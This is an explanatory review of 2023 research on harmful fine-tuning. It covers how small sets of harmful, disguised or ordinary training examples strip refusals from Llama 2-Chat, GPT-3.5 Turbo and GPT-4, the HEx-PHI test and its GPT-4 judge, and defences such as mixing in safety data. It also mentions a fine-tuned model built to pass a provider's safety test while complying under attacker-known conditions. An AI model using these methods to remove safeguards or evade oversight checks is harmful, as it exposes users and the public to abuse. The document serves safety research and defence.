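# The 2023 Origins of Harmful Fine-Tuning Research: Commercial APIs, Open Weights and the Shared Test Setup

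## Safety training and fine-tuning access in 2023

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens or removes a language model's refusals, intentionally or not. It starts from an aligned model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Companies routinely fine-tune general-purpose models on their own examples to get a better summariser or customer-service agent. Research on harmful fine-tuning accelerated in early October 2023, when two papers appeared about a day apart. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the refusals from eight freely downloadable chat models with 100 training examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did much the same with as few as ten examples, and one of their two targets was a commercial model available only through OpenAI's paid service.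 More attacks followed before the end of the year, and in 2024 researchers working on defences turned this kind of experiment into a standard test.

### How Llama 2-Chat learned to refuse

Most of these papers attacked Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model whose safety training the company described at length. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, first trained a base model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. They chose not to remove toxic material, partly so that the model could later be used for tasks such as detecting hate speech. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It learns to answer questions, and to decline some of them, through later training. Meta used three steps for the safety part of that training.

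The first was supervised fine-tuning. Annotators wrote prompts they thought might draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer themselves, and the model trained on the pairs. The model learned to answer safely after only a few thousand demonstrations, and Meta stopped collecting them because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

Meta next used reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator wrote a risky prompt, compared several answers from the model and picked the safest. Meta used these choices to train a second network, a reward model, that gives any prompt x and answer y a score r(x, y). Its training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the answer the annotator chose, y_r is the one rejected, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well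 above the rejected one. Meta then had the chat model generate answers, scored them with the reward model, and trained the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, context distillation, Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of risky prompts, which made the model answer more carefully. Meta then trained the model to give those careful answers without the instruction. Some of these answers were vaguer than the originals, so Meta kept the new version only where the reward model scored it higher.

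These measures worked on Meta's tests. The share of toxic output on one benchmark fell from 24.60% for the 70-billion-parameter base model to 0.01% for the chat version (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts). On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate at which expert testers found successful attack prompts fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour after several rounds of repair. The training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless prompts containing a word like "bomb". But these tests measured how a finished model responds to prompts, not how it behaves after somebody else trains it further. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) criticised Meta for leaving out that threat.

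### One objective for adding and removing refusals

Meta's supervised step and the attacks of late 2023 rest on the same calculation. Take m training examples, each a prompt x_i with a target answer y_i, and a model with weights θ. Fine-tuning looks for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

L(Δθ) = − Σ log p(y_i | x_i; θ + Δθ), summed over i = 1, …, m.

p(y_i | x_i; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the updated model gives to the target answer. Qi and colleagues write the objective this way, except that they split the prompt into a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the user's message. Because a model produces its answer token by token, the logarithm is a sum with one term for each token of the answer. In Meta's version, prompt tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model is trained to reply to requests but not to write them.

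The same training method can make a model more or less likely to refuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an aligned model, given a harmful request, opens with a refusal with probability 0.95 and with a compliant phrase with probability 0.01. A training example whose answer refuses contributes −ln 0.95, about 0.05, to the loss at that point, and the weights barely change. An example whose answer complies contributes −ln 0.01, about 4.6, and produces a large update towards compliance. If the two probabilities were swapped, as they might be in a model before safety training, the refusing example would produce the large update, towards refusal. The formula has no term for whether an answer is safe, so the direction depends only on the training data.

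It has no term for preserving earlier behaviour either, so safety can be damaged even by benign fine-tuning, which means training on ordinary data with no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found such damage. They suggest it may happen because the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

Gade and colleagues hypothesize that safety fine-tuning is reversible and that fine-tuning should be at least as good at removing safeguards as at adding them. They point out that people can get dangerous answers out of safety-trained models with prompts alone, so the underlying capability must still be there. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how many examples are needed to remove the safeguards. Meta's safety data ran to roughly 100,000 examples, and undoing their effect could have taken a comparable number.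 The researchers had to find out by experiment that a hundred or even ten could be enough.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The objective does not specify which weights may change. In full fine-tuning they all do, so Δθ has as many entries as the model has parameters, and training software usually stores additional running statistics for each one. For a large model, the memory this requires is the main obstacle.

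Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to them. Consider a single weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into Wx. With LoRA the output becomes

h = Wx + BAx,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts out as all zeros, the model behaves at first exactly as it did before.

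GPT-3, the largest model in Hu and colleagues' experiments, has square attention matrices with d = k = 12,288. Each holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights, all of which full fine-tuning adjusts. With r = 4, B and A have 12,288 × 4 = 49,152 entries each, so LoRA trains 98,304 numbers, or one for every 1,536 in the original matrix. The reduction across the whole model was larger still, because Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to only two kinds of matrix. The file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, one can add BA to W and store the sum, which gives a model of the usual size and speed.

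LoRA minimises the same loss as full fine-tuning, so it too can add or remove refusals. But the attacks were cheap even without LoRA or similar methods, and Gade and colleagues retrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat that way for under $200. LoRA matters more for the 70-billion-parameter version, where memory is a constraint.

### Downloaded weights and a paid service

In the summer of 2023, outsiders gained two different ways to continue a model's training. In July, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. On 22 August, OpenAI opened a fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 Turbo (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*, 2023). A fine-tuning API, which papers also call fine-tuning-as-a-service, is a paid service in which the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model and hosts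 the result.

| | Llama 2 weights | GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning API |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Anyone with a copy | OpenAI |
| Who sets the training options? | Whoever runs the training | OpenAI, apart from the number of passes through the data |
| Who can inspect the training data? | Whoever runs the training | The customer and OpenAI |
| Who can withdraw the model? | Nobody, once copies circulate | OpenAI |

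According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the company screened uploaded training data from the start with its standard moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4, in order to preserve the default model's safety features. Fine-tuning was cheap, at $2.40 for three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues report that the number of passes was the only setting they could control. They could use the finished model but had no access to its weights.

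Meta set its own conditions for Llama 2, requiring users to accept a licence and an acceptable use policy, but these terms cannot stop someone from training the model on their own machine. Gade and colleagues note that a developer that publishes weights also gives up the ability to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Meta's effective control was its decision whether to release a model. It used that control once, when it held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it sufficiently.

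In practice, a developer cannot recall open weights after release, whereas an API provider can cut off a customer's access. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour by fine-tuning or other means. Other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

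A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk profile of closed models closer to that of open ones. The comparison is fair when it comes to whether a customer can remove refusals, but much less fair for what happens afterwards, because OpenAI can still read the data, test the resulting model and shut it down. Defences that rely on any of these powers are unavailable for downloaded weights.

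Qi and colleagues used one threat model for both commercial APIs and open weights. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender controls. Their attacker designs the training data but otherwise uses the training method that the vendor recommends or enforces. They set this limit so that the threat model would also cover the closed service. Yang and colleagues worked only with open weights, so they did not need this limit and chose their own training settings.

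### Self-destructing and "uncensored" models

Before either paper appeared, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) already assumed in *Self-Destructing Models* that model weights would reach people who would misuse them. Meta's first Llama model leaked despite a restricted release, and someone fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan and deployed it there. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues asked whether a developer could train a model to resist later training on a harmful task while staying useful for others. They set a strict standard for success, under which the released model should be no easier for an attacker to train on the harmful task than a network with random weights.

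Their method has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that this attack works poorly, while also training the model on the task it is supposed to keep. In the experiment, the model had to identify people's professions from short biographies but be useless for identifying their gender. Sixteen inner steps were enough to keep the attacker's performance near that of a random network, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings.

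The experiment used a very small model, BERT-tiny, on a classification task, a setting very different from a chatbot. The harm also differed, because Henderson and colleagues wanted to stop a model from acquiring an ability, whereas the attacks of 2023 exposed abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed. The work is still directly linked to Qi and colleagues' paper, on which Peter Henderson is one of the two senior authors.

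Hobbyists had been publishing chat models without refusals for months. *Uncensored Models*, a blog post by Hartford from around May 2023, explains that many open chat models had learned to refuse by training on answers from ChatGPT. Hartford removed the refusals from a set of such answers and trained Meta's original LLaMA base model on the rest. He defended the result on grounds that included fiction writing, cultural diversity and an owner's right to decide what their computer does. This was not strictly an attack on an aligned model, because the base model had no safety training to undo.

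Some of these models were also used to run malicious services. *Malla* (2024) identified two such services that ran on Pygmalion-13B, a LLaMA derivative fine-tuned on sexual and other adult content. So by October 2023 people already knew that chat models without refusals could exist. The new finding was that a developer's expensive safety training could be removed so easily, even through a closed commercial service.

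### The papers of October to December 2023

- **About 4 October:** Yang and colleagues' *Shadow Alignment*, on eight open-weight models from five organisations.
- **5 October:** Qi and colleagues, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat.
- **Later in October:** Bhardwaj and Poria's *Language Model Unalignment*, on ChatGPT and several open-weight models.
- **End of October:** Lermen and colleagues' paper on removing the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with LoRA, and *BadLlama*, from an overlapping team, on the 13-billion-parameter version.
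- **November:** Zhan and colleagues' *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*.
- **December:** Pelrine and colleagues' *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, which covers fine-tuning among other new features.

The first two papers appeared only a day apart, which is too short a time for one group to borrow the other's method, so the two groups almost certainly arrived at any common features separately. By the end of the month, at least one other group knew of this work, since Gade and colleagues cite the results of both papers.

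## One study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

Qi and colleagues were the first of these groups to attack a closed commercial model and an open-weight model in the same study. They fine-tuned both on openly harmful examples, on examples that only looked innocent and on ordinary public datasets, then tested the resulting models on the same 330 harmful requests. Defence researchers later borrowed much of this design, so its details matter more than those of a one-off experiment.

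### An attacker who controls only the data

In this study, Qi and colleagues consider only attackers who want a model that no longer follows its safety rules, whether they work through OpenAI's API or on downloaded weights.

One threat model can cover both cases because it limits the attacker to the vendor's default training algorithm. An attack that needed its own loss function, or direct edits to the weights, could not work through the API. Because the attacker needs only the data, Qi and colleagues could try the same attack in both settings and compare the results. The limit is less realistic for open-weight models, where an attacker can change anything. The Llama 2 results therefore show how little an attacker needs, but they are much weaker evidence of how far a more inventive one could get.

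Qi and colleagues' assumption of default training holds fully for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only partly for Llama 2. The Llama 2 attacks used the standard loss and optimiser from Meta's official fine-tuning recipe, but with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and batches of 10 examples instead of 128. When Qi and colleagues later tried the higher rate on ordinary data, they described it as more aggressive than the guidelines. For their attacks with LoRA and similar methods, they searched for the settings that worked best, and none of these choices were available to an API customer.

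In addition to the threat model, Qi and colleagues consider a scenario with no attacker. They imagine a company that fine-tunes an aligned model as a chatbot for high school students, trusting the original model's safety and taking no precautions. If the training weakens the model's refusals, students may discover the problem before the company does, because nobody is looking for it.

### Keeping the comparison fair

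Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and one closed model, OpenAI's 0613 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used full fine-tuning for Llama 2-Chat unless they note otherwise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could adjust only the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Every training example for both models consisted of a system prompt, one user message and the answer the model should learn to give.

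System prompts can make a model more or less cautious without any training. To control for this, Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing for each dataset, and tested the original model with that prompt too. Their results therefore include several starting rates for the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0% to 5.5%, each measured with a different prompt. The fair comparison for a fine-tuned model is with the starting rate for the same dataset.

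### 330 prompts and a GPT-4 judge

Qi and colleagues knew of no earlier safety test that properly covered companies' lists of forbidden uses, so they built one from OpenAI's usage policy and Meta's policy for Llama 2. It has 30 prompts in each of 11 categories, which range from malware, fraud and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. Many of the prompts are reworked requests from a public Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. The rest came from another public collection and from language models.

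Qi and colleagues left some forbidden uses out of their tests, including legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, because the original models already complied with most such requests. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what fine-tuning changes, but it means the near-zero starting rates apply only to rules that the companies' safety training already enforced.

GPT-4 graded each answer using the company's policy, the harmful request and a scale from 1 to 5. An answer that declines or steers away gets a 1, and one that gives a warning or harmless generalities gets a 2. Related content without proper precautions gets a 3, and clearly prohibited content that still falls short of what the user wanted gets a 4. An answer that fully carries out the request gets a 5. Qi and colleagues report the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the percentage of answers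 that scored 5. The judge applied OpenAI's policy to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's policy to Llama 2, so a small difference between the two models' results may reflect the different policies.

The researchers had good reason not to use existing tools. After the attack with 100 harmful examples, the judge gave a 5 to 91.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3% of them. Two other classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, each flagged under 3%. These tools look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss a polite, competent answer about fraud.

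A cruder method, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase, came much closer at 90.9%. This keyword method makes mistakes in both directions. It counted an answer as harmful when the model had responded to a request for medical disinformation with an article rebutting the false claim, and it missed a harmful answer because the model had added that the activity was illegal. Such errors matter more when fine-tuning does less damage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning on one ordinary dataset, the keyword figure was 44.6% and the judge's was 31.8%.

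Four of the researchers checked the judge against their own grades on 400 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.539 on the full five-point scale, which is only moderate, and 0.792 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with the dividing line at 3. The second result is reassuring about the broad picture, but the headline harmfulness rate counts only the 5s, a stricter threshold than the one they checked, and the graders were members of the team.

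### From an unnamed test set to HEx-PHI

In October 2023 the test set had no name, and Qi and colleagues did not publish it. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers had looked usable in the real world, and the team worried that the test prompts would help people get such answers. They offered to share the prompts only with selected researchers on request.

By the time Qi and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024, they had renamed the test set HEx-PHI and given it a page on Hugging Face. Researchers now have to sign an agreement and apply for access, and the team reviews each application by hand. The test itself was unchanged, with 330 prompts in 11 categories, and the main results were identical to those in the first version.

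Later papers describe it the same way. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) gives the full name as Human-Extended Policy-Oriented Harmful Instruction and lists the same 11 categories of 30 prompts. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) also counts 330 prompts, and follows Qi and colleagues in training on a set of 100 harmful examples. *HarmRLVR* (2025), however, tests on 300 prompts, leaving out the category on child sexual abuse material to avoid negative social effects.

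*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also changes the judge, keeping the original grading instructions but giving them to GPT-4o, a newer model. Two papers can therefore both report results on HEx-PHI while using different numbers of prompts and different judges, so a gap of a few percentage points between them may not reflect a real difference.

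### Ten, fifty and a hundred harmful examples

For the simplest attack, Qi and colleagues drew 10, 50 or 100 examples from the Anthropic dataset, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complies. They checked by hand that every example was harmful and that none appeared in the test set. They then fine-tuned both models on this data for five epochs.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo: average score | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmfulness rate | Llama 2-Chat 7B: average score | Llama 2-Chat 7B: harmfulness rate |
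|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.13 | 1.8% | 1.06 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.75 | 88.8% | 3.58 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 4.71 | 87.0% | 4.52 | 80.3% |
| 100 | 4.82 | 91.8% | 4.54 | 80.0% |

The original GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 6 of the 330 requests, and the version trained on 100 examples complied with 303. Llama 2 went from 1 to 264.

Ten examples did nearly all the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only about half of it to Llama 2. If 50% of Llama 2's answers scored 5 and the overall average was 3.58, the remaining answers must have averaged about 2.2, which is close to a refusal or a harmless generality. This suggests that Llama 2 mostly either complied fully or responded cautiously, depending on the request.

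The Llama 2 run with 10 examples took only five gradient steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change each weight to make the target answers more likely, and updates all the weights at once. The batch size was 10, so each pass through the 10 examples took one step, and the run made five passes. By the same arithmetic, the 50-example run took 25 steps and the 100-example run took 50.

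On Llama 2, the 50-example file brought five times as many updates as the 10-example file, so either the extra examples or the extra updates could explain the rise from 50.0% to 80.3%. The table does show that Llama 2's rate had levelled off by 50 examples and 25 steps. Qi and colleagues also varied the number of epochs with the 100-example file and found that the attack was not very sensitive to it.

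Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples cost less than $0.20, which is consistent with OpenAI's prices. OpenAI charged $2.40 for three passes through 100,000 tokens, so $0.20 would cover 25,000 tokens, or 500 tokens per example in each of the five passes. That is enough for a fairly long answer. The figure excludes the researchers' time and the cost of grading, but an attacker would not need the grading.

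Many of the test prompts came from the same Anthropic dataset as the training examples, but two other results suggest that the effect was not limited to similar requests. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions from another research group, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to refuse 85.0% and Llama 2 95.6% after training on the 100 examples, compared with under 1% for the original models. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered harmful prompts that OpenAI had published in its GPT-4 technical report as examples of what safety training prevents. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude that the training uncovers bad behaviour that the guardrails had been holding back, rather than adding new bad behaviour. That is by far the most likely explanation, given how few examples there were and how wide the range of topics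 was.

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks like the more badly damaged model on the 330 prompts graded by the GPT-4 judge, but Llama 2 looks worse on AdvBench, which Qi and colleagues graded with the keyword method. Because the ranking changes with the test, it would be unwise to conclude from this study that either model was more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

The models mostly kept their other abilities after the attack. On MT-Bench, which rates general ability from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on the 100 harmful examples, still well above the 6.86 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. On a handful of legal tasks, it got worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly better at questions that needed a written answer.

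In the first version of their paper, Qi and colleagues interpreted these results as a sign that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues later suggested how the protection might fail. They shifted the weights of popular open-weight models in random directions and found that safety held steady near the original weights, then collapsed abruptly further out. They call the stable region a safety basin. Unlike these random shifts, fine-tuning on harmful examples pushes the weights in one particular direction and may reach the edge of the basin much sooner.

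Qi and colleagues also showed that the training data need not be openly harmful. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no overtly harmful content raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama 2. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples.

### Damage from ordinary data

The paper's most surprising result came from fine-tuning on benign data. Qi and colleagues used three public datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, is used to train language models to discuss images, and they used 80,000 of its examples. They trained for one epoch and, for Llama 2, used the official learning rate and batch size.

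| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama 2-Chat 7B: before | Llama 2-Chat 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | not applicable | 0% | 18.8% |

The harmfulness rate rose in all five cases, but the effect was far weaker than that of harmful data. Llama 2 fully complied with 16.1% of the requests after one pass through Alpaca, which takes about 390 gradient steps in batches of 128. It had fully complied with 50.0% after five steps on harmful examples.

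Qi and colleagues filtered two of the "ordinary" datasets before training. They searched Alpaca and Dolly for phrases typical of safety-related answers and removed the examples that contained them, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. They wanted to simulate a customer who had taken no safety precautions when building a dataset, which is reasonable because a company's file of customer-service conversations may well contain no refusals. But someone who used Alpaca unchanged would also have trained on those 1,902 examples, and might have seen less damage. Training on LLaVA-Instruct also involved attaching an image-reading network to Llama 2, and some of the damage could come from that change.

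The size of the effect also depends on the test. On AdvBench, Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca failed to refuse only 5.2% of requests, compared with 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finding that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals seems solid, since it appeared in both models and on both tests, but how much it weakens them is much less certain.

Training settings made a large difference. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca for one epoch with two learning rates and four batch sizes, and measured the harmfulness rate each time:

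| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (official) | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the rate of harmful responses at every batch size. Smaller batches generally raised it too, although batch sizes of 64 and 128 gave similar results. With the worst combination, a customer with no bad intentions would have ended up with a model nearly as compliant with harmful requests as the one trained on 10 harmful examples.

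Qi and colleagues suggest that large, unstable updates push the model further from its safety training. Their experiment with longer training argues against a simpler explanation for the batch-size effect, that smaller batches mean more updates (a batch of 16 gives eight times as many steps per epoch as a batch of 128). Training for five epochs instead of one at the official settings also multiplies the number of steps, yet Llama 2's harmfulness rate fell slightly, from 16.1% to 13.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 31.8% to 23.0%. The researchers think that models trained for too long on Alpaca became worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. If so, part of the drop in harmfulness reflects lost ability rather than restored caution.

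In every benign run, the damage to both models was greatest on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suspect that the companies' safety data included little on these topics, though they say the original training text could be responsible. They found no item in Meta's policy matching economic harm or political campaigning, which may help explain Llama 2's weakness there but can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

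### LoRA and two similar methods

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tested whether lighter methods would leave Llama 2's refusals intact. They tried LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning. The last two freeze the original weights and learn a small set of extra vectors that the model uses as it processes text.

| Training data | Original model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
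|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| Alpaca, one epoch | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

In the appendix's tests with harmful examples, LoRA did as much damage as full fine-tuning. This matters because many people with modest hardware would use LoRA. Prefix tuning did about half as much damage, even after Qi and colleagues searched for its best settings.

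The Alpaca results don't allow a fair comparison between full fine-tuning and the lighter methods, which look worse. The three lighter runs used batches of 16 and the full run used 128, and the learning rates also differed. Full fine-tuning with batches of 16 gave 23.6%, almost as bad as the lighter methods. A cautious reading is that none of the methods protected the model from benign fine-tuning, and that the study can't rank them.

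### Mixing safety examples back in

A provider that controls the training can add its own data to the customer's file. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding harmful requests paired with refusals from the dataset described in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2024). Under the same training objective, the added examples push the model back towards refusal.

| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
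|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% |
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca | 500 | 19.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% |

This is a big improvement against the attack for very little work. But most of the gain came from the first 50 examples, and doubling that number to 100 lowered the rate by only another 3.4 points. At 23.0%, the model still fully complied with about 76 of the 330 requests, compared with 6 for the original. Qi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference between simple training on refusals and the more elaborate process, with human feedback, that originally made the model safe.

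On Alpaca, the harmfulness rate stopped falling at around 20%, well above the starting rate of 5.5%, and the last 500 safety examples brought no further improvement. The researchers had already removed 1,902 safety-related examples from this dataset, so the experiment partly measures the effect of putting a small amount of such data back.

Adding safety data is not a complete defence. The amount that works against 100 harmful examples may not work against a thousand, and Qi and colleagues did not try larger attacks. They also didn't measure how the added data affects the customer's own task. Bianchi and colleagues found that too much safety data makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For downloaded weights, the defence can at most be a default setting, which an attacker can switch off.

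A provider could also test each fine-tuned model and withhold those that fail. Qi and colleagues recommend this, but they also built a model that nearly passed such a test. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the test and 63.3% under conditions only the attacker would know.

### What OpenAI's filter missed

OpenAI was already screening uploaded data, but this stopped none of these attacks. Qi and colleagues report that the screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. When they ran OpenAI's public moderation tool on the same data, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Their GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst possible score, so OpenAI could have built a much stronger filter in 2023 with a model it already owned. Qi and colleagues guess that the company had set its filter conservatively, and they point out that inspecting customers' files more closely raises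 privacy and intellectual property questions.

The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing. They warned that the company might add protections in response and that repeat experiments could then give different numbers, a trade-off they accepted for a safer service. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo results describe the API in roughly its first six weeks. The Llama 2 results still apply, because the weights people downloaded in 2023 behave as they did then.

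### The policy claim and the limits of the evidence

Qi and colleagues argue that policy discussions have mostly assumed that outsiders cannot modify the most advanced models, and have treated closed models as safer for that reason. Fine-tuning APIs weaken that assumption. In the October 2023 version of their paper, they already claim that these APIs bring closed models' risk profile "closer to that of open-access models", though they acknowledge that closed models have more options for protection. The Stanford policy brief later repeated the claim about risk.

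At ICLR, Qi and colleagues wrote that the APIs narrow the gap in risk between closed and open models "to some degree". The same seven researchers went further in the policy brief, published as Henderson and colleagues. They describe removing the guardrails as just as easy and affordable on closed models as on open ones, and at one point they call the resulting risks the same. The experiments support the claim about ease and cost, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the autumn of 2023, but they don't show that the risks are the same, because there were defences that only OpenAI could enforce.

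The policy passage also goes beyond the experiments by naming the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 among the capable models that the study shows to be easy to modify. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned only the 7-billion-parameter version. They suggest that GPT-4 might still be out of attackers' reach, but they did not test it.

The practical advice in the policy brief is better supported. Henderson and colleagues want providers to warn customers that safety may not survive fine-tuning, and want companies to share their safety data and tools so that customers can restore what training has removed. They also ask for legal protection for researchers who test models in this way. Qi and colleagues doubt that current law clearly makes anyone responsible if a customer's training removes a safeguard and someone is harmed. They think the customer's intervention may break the causal link between the developer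 and the harm.

All of these arguments depend on the harmfulness rate, which measures whether an answer contains what a policy forbids. It doesn't measure how much harm the answer could do, whether the instructions would work, or whether the reader could have found them with a search engine. A persuasive campaign message and working malware both count as a 5. Qi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that judging the realism, practicality and magnitude of such harms would take experts from many fields, which they leave to future work. A rise from 1.8% to 91.8% is therefore strong evidence that a model has stopped refusing, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it has become.

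## Attacks on GPT-4 and ChatGPT through paid fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues left open whether GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, would keep its refusals better than GPT-3.5 Turbo had. Zhan, Fang and colleagues showed in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (November 2023) that it did not, using 340 training examples to make GPT-4 answer about 95% of their harmful test prompts.

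When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August, it promised that GPT-4 fine-tuning would follow that autumn. GPT-4 fine-tuning was not yet generally available when Zhan and colleagues tested it as part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI. In red-teaming, outsiders attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find.

### GPT-4 after 340 examples

Zhan and colleagues began with 598 harmful prompts, 520 from AdvBench and 78 written by three undergraduate research assistants who worked through OpenAI's usage policy item by item. The team randomly set aside 59 prompts for testing and collected answers to the remaining 539. One author then read the answers and removed those that weren't harmful, which left 340 prompt-answer pairs, or 87,743 tokens. As in Qi and colleagues' study, the only training setting the team could change was the number of epochs.

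For the test, one author generated the models' answers and another labelled them single-blind, without knowing which model had written which answer. An answer counted as harmful if it gave useful information for the malicious request, even if it also tried to discourage the user. This standard is looser than Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate, which counts only answers given the worst score on a five-point scale.

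The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 prompts (6.8%), as did the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fine-tuned GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56 (94.9%). The four requests the original models accepted were mild: tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Zhan and colleagues think it is unclear whether three of these broke OpenAI's rules, so the original models' true rate of harmful answers was probably close to zero.

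The test used only 59 prompts, so each one is worth 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around 56 out of 59 runs from roughly 86% to 98%. This hardly affects the main finding, because sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference between 4 and 56. The small sample matters more for the team's original question of whether a stronger model resists better. Their main results also include no harmful-answer rate for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 91.8% that Qi and colleagues measured on that model comes from different prompts and a different judge. The experiment shows that GPT-4's greater ability did not protect it, but not whether it was slightly harder or easier to attack than its predecessor.

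I would worry more about where the test prompts came from.

Zhan and colleagues drew the test prompts behind the 95% figure from the same pool as the training prompts, and 87% of that pool was AdvBench. The figure therefore describes requests similar to the training data. They also wrote 16 harder, less familiar requests on more dangerous subjects, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly. It answered the other six only after preparatory conversation, which did not work on the original GPT-4.

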